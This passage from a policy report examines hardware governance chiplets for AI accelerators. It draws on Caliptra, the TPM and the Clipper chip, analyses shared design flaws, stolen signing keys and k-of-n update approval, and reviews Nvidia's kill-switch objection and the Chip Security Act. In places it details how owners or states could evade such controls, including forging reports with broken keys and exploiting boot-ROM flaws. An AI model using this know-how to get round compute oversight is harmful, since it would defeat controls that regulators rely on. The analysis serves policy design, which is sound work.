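
Caliptra has also had the kind of outside review that a governance chiplet would need. In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group (2023) to assess it under an Open Compute Project program, and the assessment produced a 71-page report. Other outside firms use mathematical methods to check properties of the circuits, and the project publishes its tests and their results with each release. This review covers the design, but nobody in the project promises that a particular factory manufactured that design faithfully.

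### Which products contain it

MacDonald and colleagues, several of whom worked on Caliptra at Google, wrote in November 2026 that it ships in production, but they did not name a product. The examples named elsewhere are chips that manage servers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide* describes a Caliptra root of trust in ASPEED's AST2700, a controller that operators use to run servers remotely. Developers have also published start-up code for the AST2700 in a QEMU repository.

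Companies have committed to using Caliptra in more products than this list includes. The CHIPS Alliance describes it as a "committed intercept" (a planned feature of a coming product) for AMD's server chips and for the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2024. But after the 2.1 release in late 2025, the analyst firm ABI Research wrote that the vendors it covered had not yet announced individual product lines with Caliptra. It also noted that Nvidia, a Caliptra founder, has a proprietary root of trust for each of its GPU families.

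None of the named products is an AI accelerator. Four companies that wanted a small block of logic took up to four years to bring it from announcement to production, and at least one of them also kept its own design. A required governance chiplet might reach production faster because of a legal deadline, or more slowly because its makers would be reluctant.

### Extensions that oversight could use

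Several projects in the CHIPS Alliance's (2026) preview of the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit would make Caliptra more useful to an outside inspector, although their designers had other aims.

One would let data-center operators and their tenants give a device identity certificates separate from the manufacturer's. The device creates a new key and sends a certificate request that proves which device it is and what firmware it is running. A regulator could enroll accelerators the same way and then depend less on the manufacturer's records. It would still have to trust the manufacturer's original certificate at enrollment, and the owner would have to cooperate.

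Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose "package-granular attestation", in which a package is the smallest piece of firmware that someone can build, audit and update separately, not a physical chip package. Each package would be listed in a public log that nobody can edit afterward, and the hashes of all the packages would be combined into one value at start-up. An inspector could then confirm that a particular package was present without approving or even examining the rest. That would suit a regulator who needed to check one usage meter and had no legitimate reason to read a company's other code.

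Other companies are working on the separate problem of attestation across several dies. In the Rambus scheme, a central authority combines measurements from all the chiplets into a report on the whole assembly, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A governance chiplet could be that central authority.

The most consequential extension may be a plan from engineers at Marvell and Altera to make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for the rest of a chip, including its memory and PCIe connection. A chip built this way could not use its encrypted memory without Caliptra. This is a commercial version of the dependence that pairing needs. However, a chip that had already received its keys might keep running until the next restart.

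### How far Caliptra resembles a governance chiplet

Caliptra is an IP block, so chips that use it share a design but not a physical part that inspectors could sample. The alliance also argues against putting the root of trust in a separate component, because someone with reasonable skill and physical access can bypass it by tampering with its connections. It considers a root of trust inside the chip much harder to defeat. The alliance was comparing this with a chip elsewhere on the circuit board, so the argument applies less strongly to a chiplet, but Caliptra is still better evidence for a shared IP block than for a shared die.

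Demand for Caliptra came from customers, without any legal requirement. The engineers who spoke to SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. Suppliers had reason to agree, because the design was free and refusing risked losing two of the largest buyers in the world. ABI Research likewise concludes that cloud companies set the direction and that security vendors will have to follow. With a governance chiplet, the same cloud companies would be among the firms under inspection, so regulators could not count on them to press reluctant suppliers.

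Caliptra also lets the owner veto the manufacturer's firmware, because the firmware needs both parties' signatures. A regulator could ask for a third signature, and the circuits for checking it already exist, but an outsider could then stop the owner from using a machine it had bought. Companies' acceptance of Caliptra does not mean they would accept this change.

Caliptra also does not perform the harder oversight tasks, such as counting operations. It can refuse to start unapproved firmware, which is a step toward enforcing a license, but it does not control what the owner computes afterward.

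The project's threat model also assumes different attackers. It includes people who disturb the supply voltage or probe the outside of the chip, but excludes anyone who opens the package. This is sensible for a cloud company protecting its own servers, but an accelerator's owner who wanted to escape a rule could open as many packages as it could afford to destroy.

Caliptra's founding committee would be a problem in a treaty because all four members are American companies, and the Chinese government would hardly accept their vote as final on what went into its accelerators. It could copy the design, as the license allows, and have its own engineers study every line. Some CHIPS Alliance members have Chinese ties, including Huawei's US research company Futurewei, but they have no seat on Caliptra's committee.

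Much of this precedent still carries over. Competitors agreed to publish and share a part of the chip that each had kept secret, let outsiders test it, and worked out a voting rule that has remained in place through several releases. Identity and firmware checks, the most basic level of oversight, therefore have an accepted technical basis that a regulator could use without asking for a new die.

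### How the TPM spread

A TPM stores a PC's keys. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly explain that the separate-chip version releases them only if the computer's start-up measurements are right. For example, if a laptop keeps its disk encryption key in the TPM, a thief who starts the laptop with other software will not get the key.

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop the TPM in 1999. Early critics, including the security researcher Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, feared that film studios and software companies would use attestation to control what people ran on their own computers. A governance chiplet would be designed to exert similar control. The TPM's designers let owners turn it off, and in version 1.2 they added a way for a device to prove that it had a genuine TPM without revealing which one. The chip only stored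 secrets and reported measurements, so it could not stop a program from running.

Government purchasing then helped to create a market. In 2006 the US Army began to require TPMs in new computers. In July 2007 the Department of Defense told its agencies to buy new computers with a TPM where one was available, as part of a policy on encrypting sensitive data. The department was protecting its own laptops and set no rules for private buyers, but PC makers that wanted to sell to it had a reason to include TPMs in their business PCs.

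Microsoft completed the TPM's adoption by requiring it for Windows, so many people who wanted Windows got a TPM without asking for one. From July 2016, Microsoft required PC makers to include TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 computers. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires it even on computers that people already own. Many owners of older PCs had to choose between buying a new one and staying on Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended free general support in October 2025. Microsoft kept the requirement despite their complaints.

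The requirement was easier to accept partly because it specified functions rather than a particular chip. Several companies sell TPM chips, and Intel and AMD provide TPM functions in firmware on their own processors, so a PC maker may not need an extra chip. The connection between the processor and a separate TPM is exposed, which was a security reason to move TPM functions into the processor, as Microsoft later did with Pluton. For existing TPM chips, Russinovich and Kelly describe Project Kirkland, in which Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel use firmware updates to encrypt that connection.

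This is an awkward precedent for a governance chiplet because standardization succeeded but, over time, made the separate chip less necessary. If a law specified only what the governance hardware had to do, vendors would probably try to do it on their own dies. To preserve an identical part that inspectors could sample, the law would have to require the part itself.

### China's alternative to the TPM

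China did not want its computers to depend on a foreign security chip. Regulations from 1999 restricted the sale and use of foreign encryption products, and some PC makers shipped computers to China with the TPM missing or disabled. In December 2007 China's cryptography authority published a specification for its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module. The module used Chinese encryption algorithms, and Chinese companies made the chips.

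The later TPM 2.0 standard lets a manufacturer choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones, and the Chinese company Nationz makes TPMs that support them. China could therefore use the international interface with cryptography and suppliers it trusted.

This happened with a chip that does not restrict its owner or report to any government. A chiplet that could limit Chinese data centers would meet stronger resistance, particularly if an American authority signed its firmware. The compromise on TPM 2.0 suggests that rival states might accept a common interface if each used its own national chip, which resembles Aarne and Petrie's version for two rival blocs.

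### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency had developed it to give the public strong encryption without preventing wiretaps. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key.

Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it. The chip also sent an access field containing a copy of the temporary key that only the chip's permanent key could unlock. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts of the permanent key, combine them and decrypt the call.

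Using the Clipper chip was voluntary. The administration hoped that government orders would lower the price and establish a standard. It also offered easier export for products with the chip, while the law restricted the export of other strong encryption. AT&T sold a telephone attachment containing the chip for more than $1,000.

Civil liberties groups objected that the government would hold the keys to private conversations, and that both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch. Companies expected foreign customers to avoid a product that US agencies could decrypt. Cryptographers objected that the encryption algorithm was classified. The government invited five outside experts to examine it and they found no significant weakness, but this did little to reassure people who could not examine it themselves. Nearly all the public comments opposed the proposed federal standard, but the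 government adopted it in February 1994.

A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the escrow system. The receiving chip checked that the access field was valid before decrypting anything, but the check was so short that a user could find a false field that passed. The user could then use the encryption while leaving investigators with a useless key. The encryption algorithm held up, but the mechanism meant to keep users from evading escrow failed. The classified design had kept most outside researchers from looking for such mistakes earlier.

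In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would look for other approaches for computer networks. Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, and by 1996 the chip was effectively abandoned. Officials then proposed other forms of escrow, which also met wide opposition. In January 2000 the government relaxed most of its export limits on encryption.

The flaw probably did not decide the outcome, since a later version could have used a longer check. Clipper's more basic problem was that people who wanted privacy could use encryption software, some of it free, that gave the government no key, and those who did not care about encryption had no reason to spend $1,000.

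Unlike the Clipper chip, a governance chiplet need not give anyone access to the owner's data, and its design could be public. Its buyers would be a few hundred large organizations instead of everyone with a telephone. A law could also require it in every leading accelerator. Domestic buyers would then have little chance to avoid it by buying another product, because a data center cannot download a substitute for an accelerator as a caller could download encryption software. Foreign buyers would have more chance to do so, and the worry about foreign sales that American companies raised in 1993 applies almost unchanged to accelerators.

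### Benefits, keys and costs

| Design | Who wanted it | Who controls the keys | Who bore the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Large cloud companies and their suppliers | The manufacturer and the owner | Chipmakers, for a very small block that their customers requested | In production, mostly unnamed products |
| TPM | Government buyers, Microsoft and businesses with data to protect | The manufacturer and the owner | PC buyers, in the price of the machine | In most PCs, with a Chinese version |
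| Clipper | Police and intelligence agencies | Two government agencies held copies | Users who chose to buy it, and the government | Abandoned |

Whether each design was adopted corresponds most clearly to who controlled its keys. Caliptra and the TPM both hold secrets for the owner, and no government keeps a copy. A governance chiplet could avoid escrowing the owner's data keys, but somebody outside the company would still have to sign its firmware or issue its licenses. Dividing that power among several signatories would help, but Clipper also split its keys between two holders, and critics saw little protection in this because both worked for the same government.

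The column on who wanted each design is a simplification, because a part can spread without demand from its users. Windows users did not demand TPMs, and many resented the requirement. TPMs spread because someone with bargaining power wanted them and could attach them to a product that people needed. This can work even for hardware that restricts its owner. Most modern televisions contain HDCP, a copy-protection system, because the licensing rules for high-definition films require it. Accelerators are at least as hard to do without as these products, so a government with authority over the main chipmakers would have the leverage that Clipper's promoters lacked.

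Cost mattered less for Caliptra and the TPM because it was small and hidden in the price of another product. The cost of a management-bus chiplet could probably be hidden in the same way. A data-path chiplet would reduce an accelerator's computing power by 3% or more, which is too much to hide, and the owner would lose that power to a function that benefits other people. Governments could offer subsidies or easier export licenses in return. Clipper's export incentive was not enough to get it adopted, but its buyers were also free to refuse it.

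Three cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly as Clipper had a secret algorithm, a high price and an unpopular purpose. They do favor having regulators begin with the identity and firmware checks that owners already want, use government purchasing to spread them, and ask for licenses or meters later. The risk is that customers would come to see Caliptra as the first stage of a system for restricting them. Its founders might then lose the agreement that made it useful, and Kelly's warning about adding other people's good ideas to a security block would apply to governments too.

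## What a shared flaw or a stolen signing key would do

Matt Blaze found a single flaw that could be used to defeat key escrow in every Clipper chip. A governance chiplet in every advanced accelerator could fail as widely, in three ways. A design flaw would be in every chiplet, so the same attack would work on all of them. A thief with the keys that authorize updates could send every chiplet false instructions. And if accelerators need regular licenses to keep running, an outage at the office that issues them could halt working accelerators.

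A shared flaw and a stolen signing key need different remedies. Publishing the design helps outsiders find flaws but does not protect a key, and dividing a key among several holders is useless if the code that checks signatures is faulty. It also matters whether the attacker's aim is evasion (escaping a rule on their own accelerators) or sabotage (disabling someone else's).

### The 2017 Infineon flaw

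The best field evidence comes from security chips made by the German company Infineon. Many TPMs, identity cards and login tokens contained the same Infineon software library, which generated keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can work out those primes has the private key. To find primes quickly, the library gave each one the form

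*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a product of small primes, fixed for each key length, and only *k* and *a* vary. This left far fewer possibilities than choosing primes at random. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, showed that an attacker could compute the private key from the public one without ever touching the device. The rented computing cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, and on average half as much.

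The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012, including some that had passed FIPS 140-2, an earlier version of the US government standard. The researchers found it by statistically analyzing a large number of keys exported from smartcards, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. It also reports that an ordinary laptop can recognize a weak key in microseconds. This helped owners test their keys but would also have helped attackers choose targets.

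The team told Infineon about the flaw on February 1, 2017, and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Estonia, where people use identity cards to sign documents and reach government services, learned of the problem only on August 30, according to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV. The country's Information System Authority (RIA) restricted access to the database of public keys because an attacker needed only a public key, according to its *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip*.

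On November 3 the Estonian police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Engineers had written an update that switched the cards to another kind of key, which the same chips could generate safely, so most people did not need a new card. A month later, cardholders had updated about 330,000 cards, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically, and the government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives these figures and says the authority knew of no misuse.

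Other governments had to switch off the same functions. Spain disabled the certificates on its affected identity cards, according to INCIBE's *Electronic DNIs disabled due to failures in their digital signature* (2017). Slovakia deactivated electronic signatures for about 300,000 people, according to *Estonsko blokuje revoluční „internetové občanky“, hrozí krádež identity* (2017) from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

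Estonia finished its repair seven months after it heard of the flaw and 14 months after the flaw was discovered. Conditions were favorable because the people who found the flaw reported it, the cards could accept an update, and the chips already supported a safe alternative.

A governance chiplet would probably use newer algorithms than RSA, but a similar weakness in key generation would let an owner compute the chiplet's private key and sign false reports from any computer, without opening the package. Breaking a 2,048-bit key cost $20,000 on average in 2017, so impersonating 10,000 accelerators would cost $200 million. With 1,024-bit keys, it would cost less than $400,000. An attacker would get much more for their money by breaking the key that signs everyone's updates, because breaking it once gives access to every device.

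### Flaws that firmware cannot fix

The Infineon flaw was in software that vendors could replace, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had issued updates or guidance by the time the researchers disclosed it. An update helps only if the code that checks and loads it is sound. In Caliptra, that code starts with the boot ROM, which cannot be changed. If the ROM accepted forged signatures, an owner could load firmware that omits the rules each time the accelerator started. A corrected release would not help, because the owner could decline to load it.

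In 2018 Katherine Temkin and other security researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor, which Nintendo used in the Switch game console. Anyone holding an affected console could run their own code at start-up. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

The repair would cost more for a governance chiplet, because the chiplet shares a package with the compute dies and memory, and replacing it would probably mean scrapping the accelerator. Regulators would more likely stop trusting reports from the affected accelerators, inspect their owners in person and wait for newer hardware to displace the old accelerators. By the Epoch AI estimate used earlier, that displacement takes about three to four years after the next generation launches.

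Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the fixed code very small and leaving the rest in firmware, but the more the firmware controls, the more power its signers have.

Self-disablement is the most dangerous function to get wrong. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in their *Interim Report* on flexHEG, require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response on many devices at once. If a software flaw let an attacker trigger the antifuses remotely, the accelerators would be permanently disabled. A tamper-evident enclosure avoids this risk because it has no disabling mechanism.

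### One design or five

How much does sharing a design add to the danger? Suppose that five vendors each make a fifth of all accelerators, and that each vendor's own security design has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one design fails is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

and the chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If the vendors share one design with the same 10% chance of a flaw, either every accelerator has the flaw or none does.

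| Outcome | Five separate designs | One common design |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vendor's accelerators are flawed | 41% | 10% |
| At least three vendors' accelerators are flawed | 0.9% | 10% |
| All accelerators are flawed | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average share of accelerators affected | 10% | 10% |

The common design is far worse than five separate designs against sabotage, because an attacker is 10,000 times as likely to find every accelerator vulnerable. It is better against evasion, because a company that wants to escape a rule needs only one weak design and can buy all its accelerators from that vendor. The company has a 41% chance of finding a weak design among five, compared with 10% if there is only one.

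Sharing a design may also lower the 10% chance of a serious flaw, because five companies and several governments could put all their reviewers on it, much as Caliptra's members do now. If the chance fell to 2%, evasion would be about 20 times less likely than with separate designs. But the chance that every accelerator was vulnerable would still be 2,000 times higher than with separate designs, and no review could plausibly reduce it to their 0.001%.

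The example makes separate designs look safer than they are, for two reasons. First, vendors have unequal market shares. If one vendor made 80% of accelerators, there would be a 10% chance that a single flaw exposed at least 80% of the world's supply. Second, vendors' designs are not fully independent. The Infineon flaw reached products under many brands because their makers had all used the same library. Vendors that each build Caliptra into their own dies would also share its flaws, so choosing an IP block over a common chiplet does not avoid the problem.

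O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest building important parts of the security hardware from reconfigurable logic, so that their design can vary between chips and one successful attack defeats only a fraction of the chips. They also see a benefit in frequent replacement, because attackers have to start again about every two years if each new generation fixes the last one's flaws. A chiplet that stayed the same across several generations would lose that benefit, although such reuse is one attraction of the management-bus version.

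In a treaty, even a flaw that nobody uses for sabotage could be destabilizing. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to restrict AI development. Let *W* be the value of winning an unrestricted race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *d* be the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating then does not pay as long as

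*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With example values of 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *d*, the agreement holds if *p* is below 74%. When the hardware only verifies conduct, *p* should stay fairly close to 50%, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating. When the hardware enforces the rules, a bloc that secretly finds a flaw can free its own accelerators while its rival's remain restricted, which could push *p* much higher. The result depends heavily on *W*, and nobody can measure any of the three numbers. Still, the model illustrates a real drawback of enforcement, since the same restriction that prevents cheating also delays the victim's response.

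### Who can approve an update

Large hardware companies have had signing keys stolen. In 2023 extortionists published files stolen from the PC maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that the files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up firmware. The keys covered more than 100 MSI products. PC makers fuse the fingerprint of the matching public key into the hardware, so MSI could not simply send its customers a new key.

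To avoid depending on a single key, the flexHEG designs require *k* signatures from a list of *n* authorized parties. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in code:

1. The device computes a hash of the proposed firmware.
2. It ignores any signature from a party that is not on its list, and any second signature from the same party.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key.
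4. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted *k* valid signatures.

If three of five parties must sign an update, a thief needs three keys to forge one. Blocking an update also takes three parties, because if only two refuse, the other three can still approve it. In general, when *k* of *n* parties must sign, forging takes *k* keys and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. For a fixed *n*, raising *k* to make forgery harder therefore also makes blocking easier.

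The table shows this for five parties, assuming that each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given period and a separate 5% chance of being lost.

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Refusals or lost keys needed to block | Chance that lost keys block updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
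| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

A 3-of-5 rule looks like a sensible compromise, but only if the keys are independent. If all five parties had generated their keys with Infineon's library, an attacker could have computed all five from public information. The parties should hold their keys on different hardware and should not all answer to one government, as Clipper's two escrow agencies did.

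Because updates can change the list of authorized parties, a thief with three of the five keys could also replace all five parties and permanently lock out the legitimate signers. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes, such as a small majority to adjust a limit within a set range and a supermajority to replace the whole system. Changing the list of authorized parties should require at least as many signatures as replacing the whole system.

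Politics is more likely than a lost key to keep an approver from signing. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, since otherwise the others could write rules that slow only the accelerators or models that one state uses. Their basic arrangement therefore requires every approver to sign new rules. Because each version of the firmware also expires, one state could refuse every update until the world's accelerators locked. A state that had secretly freed its own accelerators from these controls would have a strong reason to do so.

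Their remedy is to let a majority extend the current version when the approvers cannot agree on a new one. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If there are only three approvers and an extension requires two, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that no approver can sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

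### Losing the service or the supplier

An accelerator that needs licenses can stop working if the issuer fails, even if no one attacks the accelerator itself. The issuer might suffer a cyberattack, lose its funding or collapse along with the treaty that created it. Location checks also depend on servers that time an accelerator's replies, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood those servers with traffic. If regulators presume that an accelerator they cannot locate is in a forbidden country, such an attack could put honest owners under suspicion.

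Renewing licenses early lets accelerators keep running through an outage. If licenses last 90 days and owners renew them every 30, the service can be down for 60 days before any accelerator stops. But a cheating owner can also keep running for up to 90 days after the issuer cuts it off. Dalrymple wanted rules that could change every ten minutes. If licenses had to be equally short, an outage would stop accelerators within ten minutes.

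A fire, a trade embargo or the discovery of tampering at the factory that makes the chiplets could cut off their supply. Existing accelerators would not be affected, but every vendor making new ones would run short of the same part at the same time. A second factory using the same public design would reduce this dependence, but inspectors would have to watch both.

### Safeguards and their limits

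An open design would have given researchers a better chance of noticing Infineon's shortcut before it reached millions of devices. Openness helps less against a deliberately hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers in which many cryptographers suspect the National Security Agency planted a weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the parts together and justify every choice. They worry more about physical defenses than about code, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure works.

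Random inspection is meant to catch tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 and physically imaging some of those. If a saboteur slips in *m* altered devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999^*m*. That is 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99% for 5,000, but less than 10% for 100. Because a small batch could get through, Aarne and Petrie also want to assign devices to customers at random, which would keep a saboteur from buying the devices it altered. This inspection cannot reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every sample will match the flawed design.

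A majority vote among three different guarantee processors guards against a flaw in any one of them. If each has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least two have one is

3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8%

When two processors must agree, as in the version for two rival blocs, the chance that both are flawed falls to 1%. But there is a 19% chance that at least one is flawed, and one flawed processor could lock the accelerator by disagreeing with the other. Redundancy therefore involves the same tradeoff between preventing evasion and preventing sabotage as update approval does. It also gives no protection if both processors run the same faulty firmware, and the circuit that compares their answers is a single point of failure. Aarne and Petrie accept that redundancy might raise the total overhead from 5% to 10%.

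A guaranteed fallback to the permanent minimum rules would let a device keep running after its firmware expired, even if updates were blocked or services were lost. Aarne and Petrie liken the fallback to a bill of rights. However, it conflicts with rollback protection, since devices would have to accept the fallback forever, and an owner could return to it deliberately to exploit a flaw. It is also hard to decide how strict the minimum should be, because a strict one would leave frontier developers almost as badly off as a shutdown, while a loose one would give them an easy way around the rules. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the hardware will probably have to work without the fallback.

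The flexHEG designs also forbid hidden reporting. The device sends out only data the owner has reviewed, and owners can compile updates from the published code themselves. Accelerators could then run in an isolated data center, which would make remote attacks much harder. These measures protect the owner's secrets better than the owner's access to computing, since an authority can still withhold a license without receiving any data.

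### Nvidia's objection

On August 5, 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about its chips, the company published a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a kill switch built into a chip is itself a vulnerability, because hackers and hostile governments could find and use it. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected a comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, which are optional software under the user's control. He likened a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

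This is a strong argument against hardware that enforces rules. If a regulator can stop accelerators, attackers have a reason to steal its keys, and a common chiplet would extend the damage to every vendor. Petrie and colleagues concede that an extra processor with extensive access to the accelerator adds opportunities for attack, though they expect its enclosure and encryption to close off others. A governance chiplet would, however, add to a risk that already exists. Nvidia's GPUs accept firmware signed with Nvidia's key, so a thief who had that key could write harmful firmware today, though they would still have to get it onto the machines.

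The main reply is that oversight does not have to include a way to stop the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne had written four months earlier, without reference to Nvidia, that tamper-evident enclosures and voluntary updates are enough when the hardware only has to prove how it was used. Location checks, for example, need no control over the compute dies. If someone stole the update keys, a forged update would take effect only where an owner installed it. If someone exploited a flaw in the chiplet, regulators might receive false reports, but data centers would keep running.

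The reply works only if the designers leave out pairing. With pairing, a compute die will not run without its chiplet, so it also stops if the chiplet fails or an attacker disables it, even if nobody intended the chiplet to enforce anything. Designers who want to rule out a kill switch therefore have to rely on seals and inspections to keep owners from removing the chiplet, and those would not deter the final owner of a smuggled accelerator.

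## What vendors, legislatures and foreign buyers have said and done

The Chip Security Act comes closer than any other US legislation to requiring oversight in AI hardware. It would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether smugglers have diverted exported accelerators to countries such as China. It avoids the kill-switch problem because it would not require a kill switch, and it would not require a new component either. By December 3, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. The concessions its sponsors made are some of the best evidence on whether a mandate for a governance chiplet could pass.

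### From introduction to the defense bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Three more members of each party joined them as original cosponsors. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the act and argues that it would make export controls more effective and make it harder for China to obtain the most advanced US technology.

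The U.S. Senate bill defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition would cover a governance chiplet, but also a software update. By July 2025, a draft published by the House Rules Committee had added examples that involved no new technology, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the *Chip Security Act* by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' page on the bill. The vote strongly suggests that both parties want to know where exported accelerators are. It does little to show that they would require particular hardware, since that version accepted an audit instead.

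Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) then proposed adding the act to the House's defense bill. Dated June 28, it is the most recent detailed text. The House passed its defense bill 219–206 on July 22, while the Senate was stalled on its own version, MeriTalk reported. In November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip bills for the final defense package.

That month smuggling became a much larger political issue. News outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of being a Chinese spy. US authorities were investigating that technology executive's former employer for smuggling GPUs into China. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling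 computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add all three bills to the defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the leaders needed. One of the other bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text.

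The act now seems more likely than not to become law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published before the hearing, the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures as much as a 65% chance of passing. Scott's approval has probably raised those odds. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wants the military spending.

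### What the June text requires

Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department would have to meet three deadlines:

1. Within 210 days of the act becoming law, it reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, including their likely cost.
2. Within 270 days, it publishes draft regulations.
3. Within a year, it issues a final rule that requires a mechanism for every covered accelerator that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.

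If the act became law in December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a US-headquartered company's attestation that it can account for all its accelerators, or a ping-based location check that runs in software or firmware. Commerce could also accept any other mechanism it found convincing and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

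The act therefore doesn't require a chiplet. The first rule is unlikely to require one either, because it must rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and nobody has built a governance chiplet. The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require either location checks that need physical changes to hardware or mechanisms that might hinder an accelerator's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop the accelerator from working outside an approved area).

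A later hardware requirement remains possible. Commerce would have to study improved mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, and could require them up to two years after completing a study. The exclusions limit only what the act directs Commerce to do, so a future secretary might argue that these powers still allow one. Opponents would answer that Congress had made its intention plain. Even if the secretary prevailed, a requirement based on the first study might not come until December 2030, and one based on the last until December 2033. New hardware would then take several years to replace old accelerators.

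Those studies could help a governance chiplet more than the first rule would. Commerce would have to examine how well anti-tampering methods work, how much they slow an accelerator, whether they introduce new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. The chiplet's designers have few measurements to answer these questions. The act would also let Commerce record each exported accelerator's location and current user, the kind of register flexHEG's inspectors would need.

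The committee's March version called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which would give Commerce more freedom to choose a weak mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the March version for allowing "periodic" inspections instead of random ones and for its long deadlines. Rehman has no legal background, but the point about inspections is sound. The smuggler who kept 2,400 chips installed in Malaysia only until inspectors had seen them would have passed a scheduled audit. But the wording does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise inspections, and the deadlines are upper limits.

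### Whom the act would cover

The act would apply only outside the United States. The table applies the June text to five cases. The last column gives the least demanding mechanism the definition allows, though Commerce could ask for more.

| Accelerator | Covered? | Least demanding mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in a US data center | No | None |
| Google TPU shipped to Google's own data center abroad | Yes | Google's periodic attestation |
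| Nvidia GPU sold to a Malaysian cloud company | Yes | A periodic audit |
| Nvidia GPU that was already abroad | Probably only if someone re-exports or transfers it | A periodic audit |
| Huawei Ascend made and used in China | Not in practice | None |

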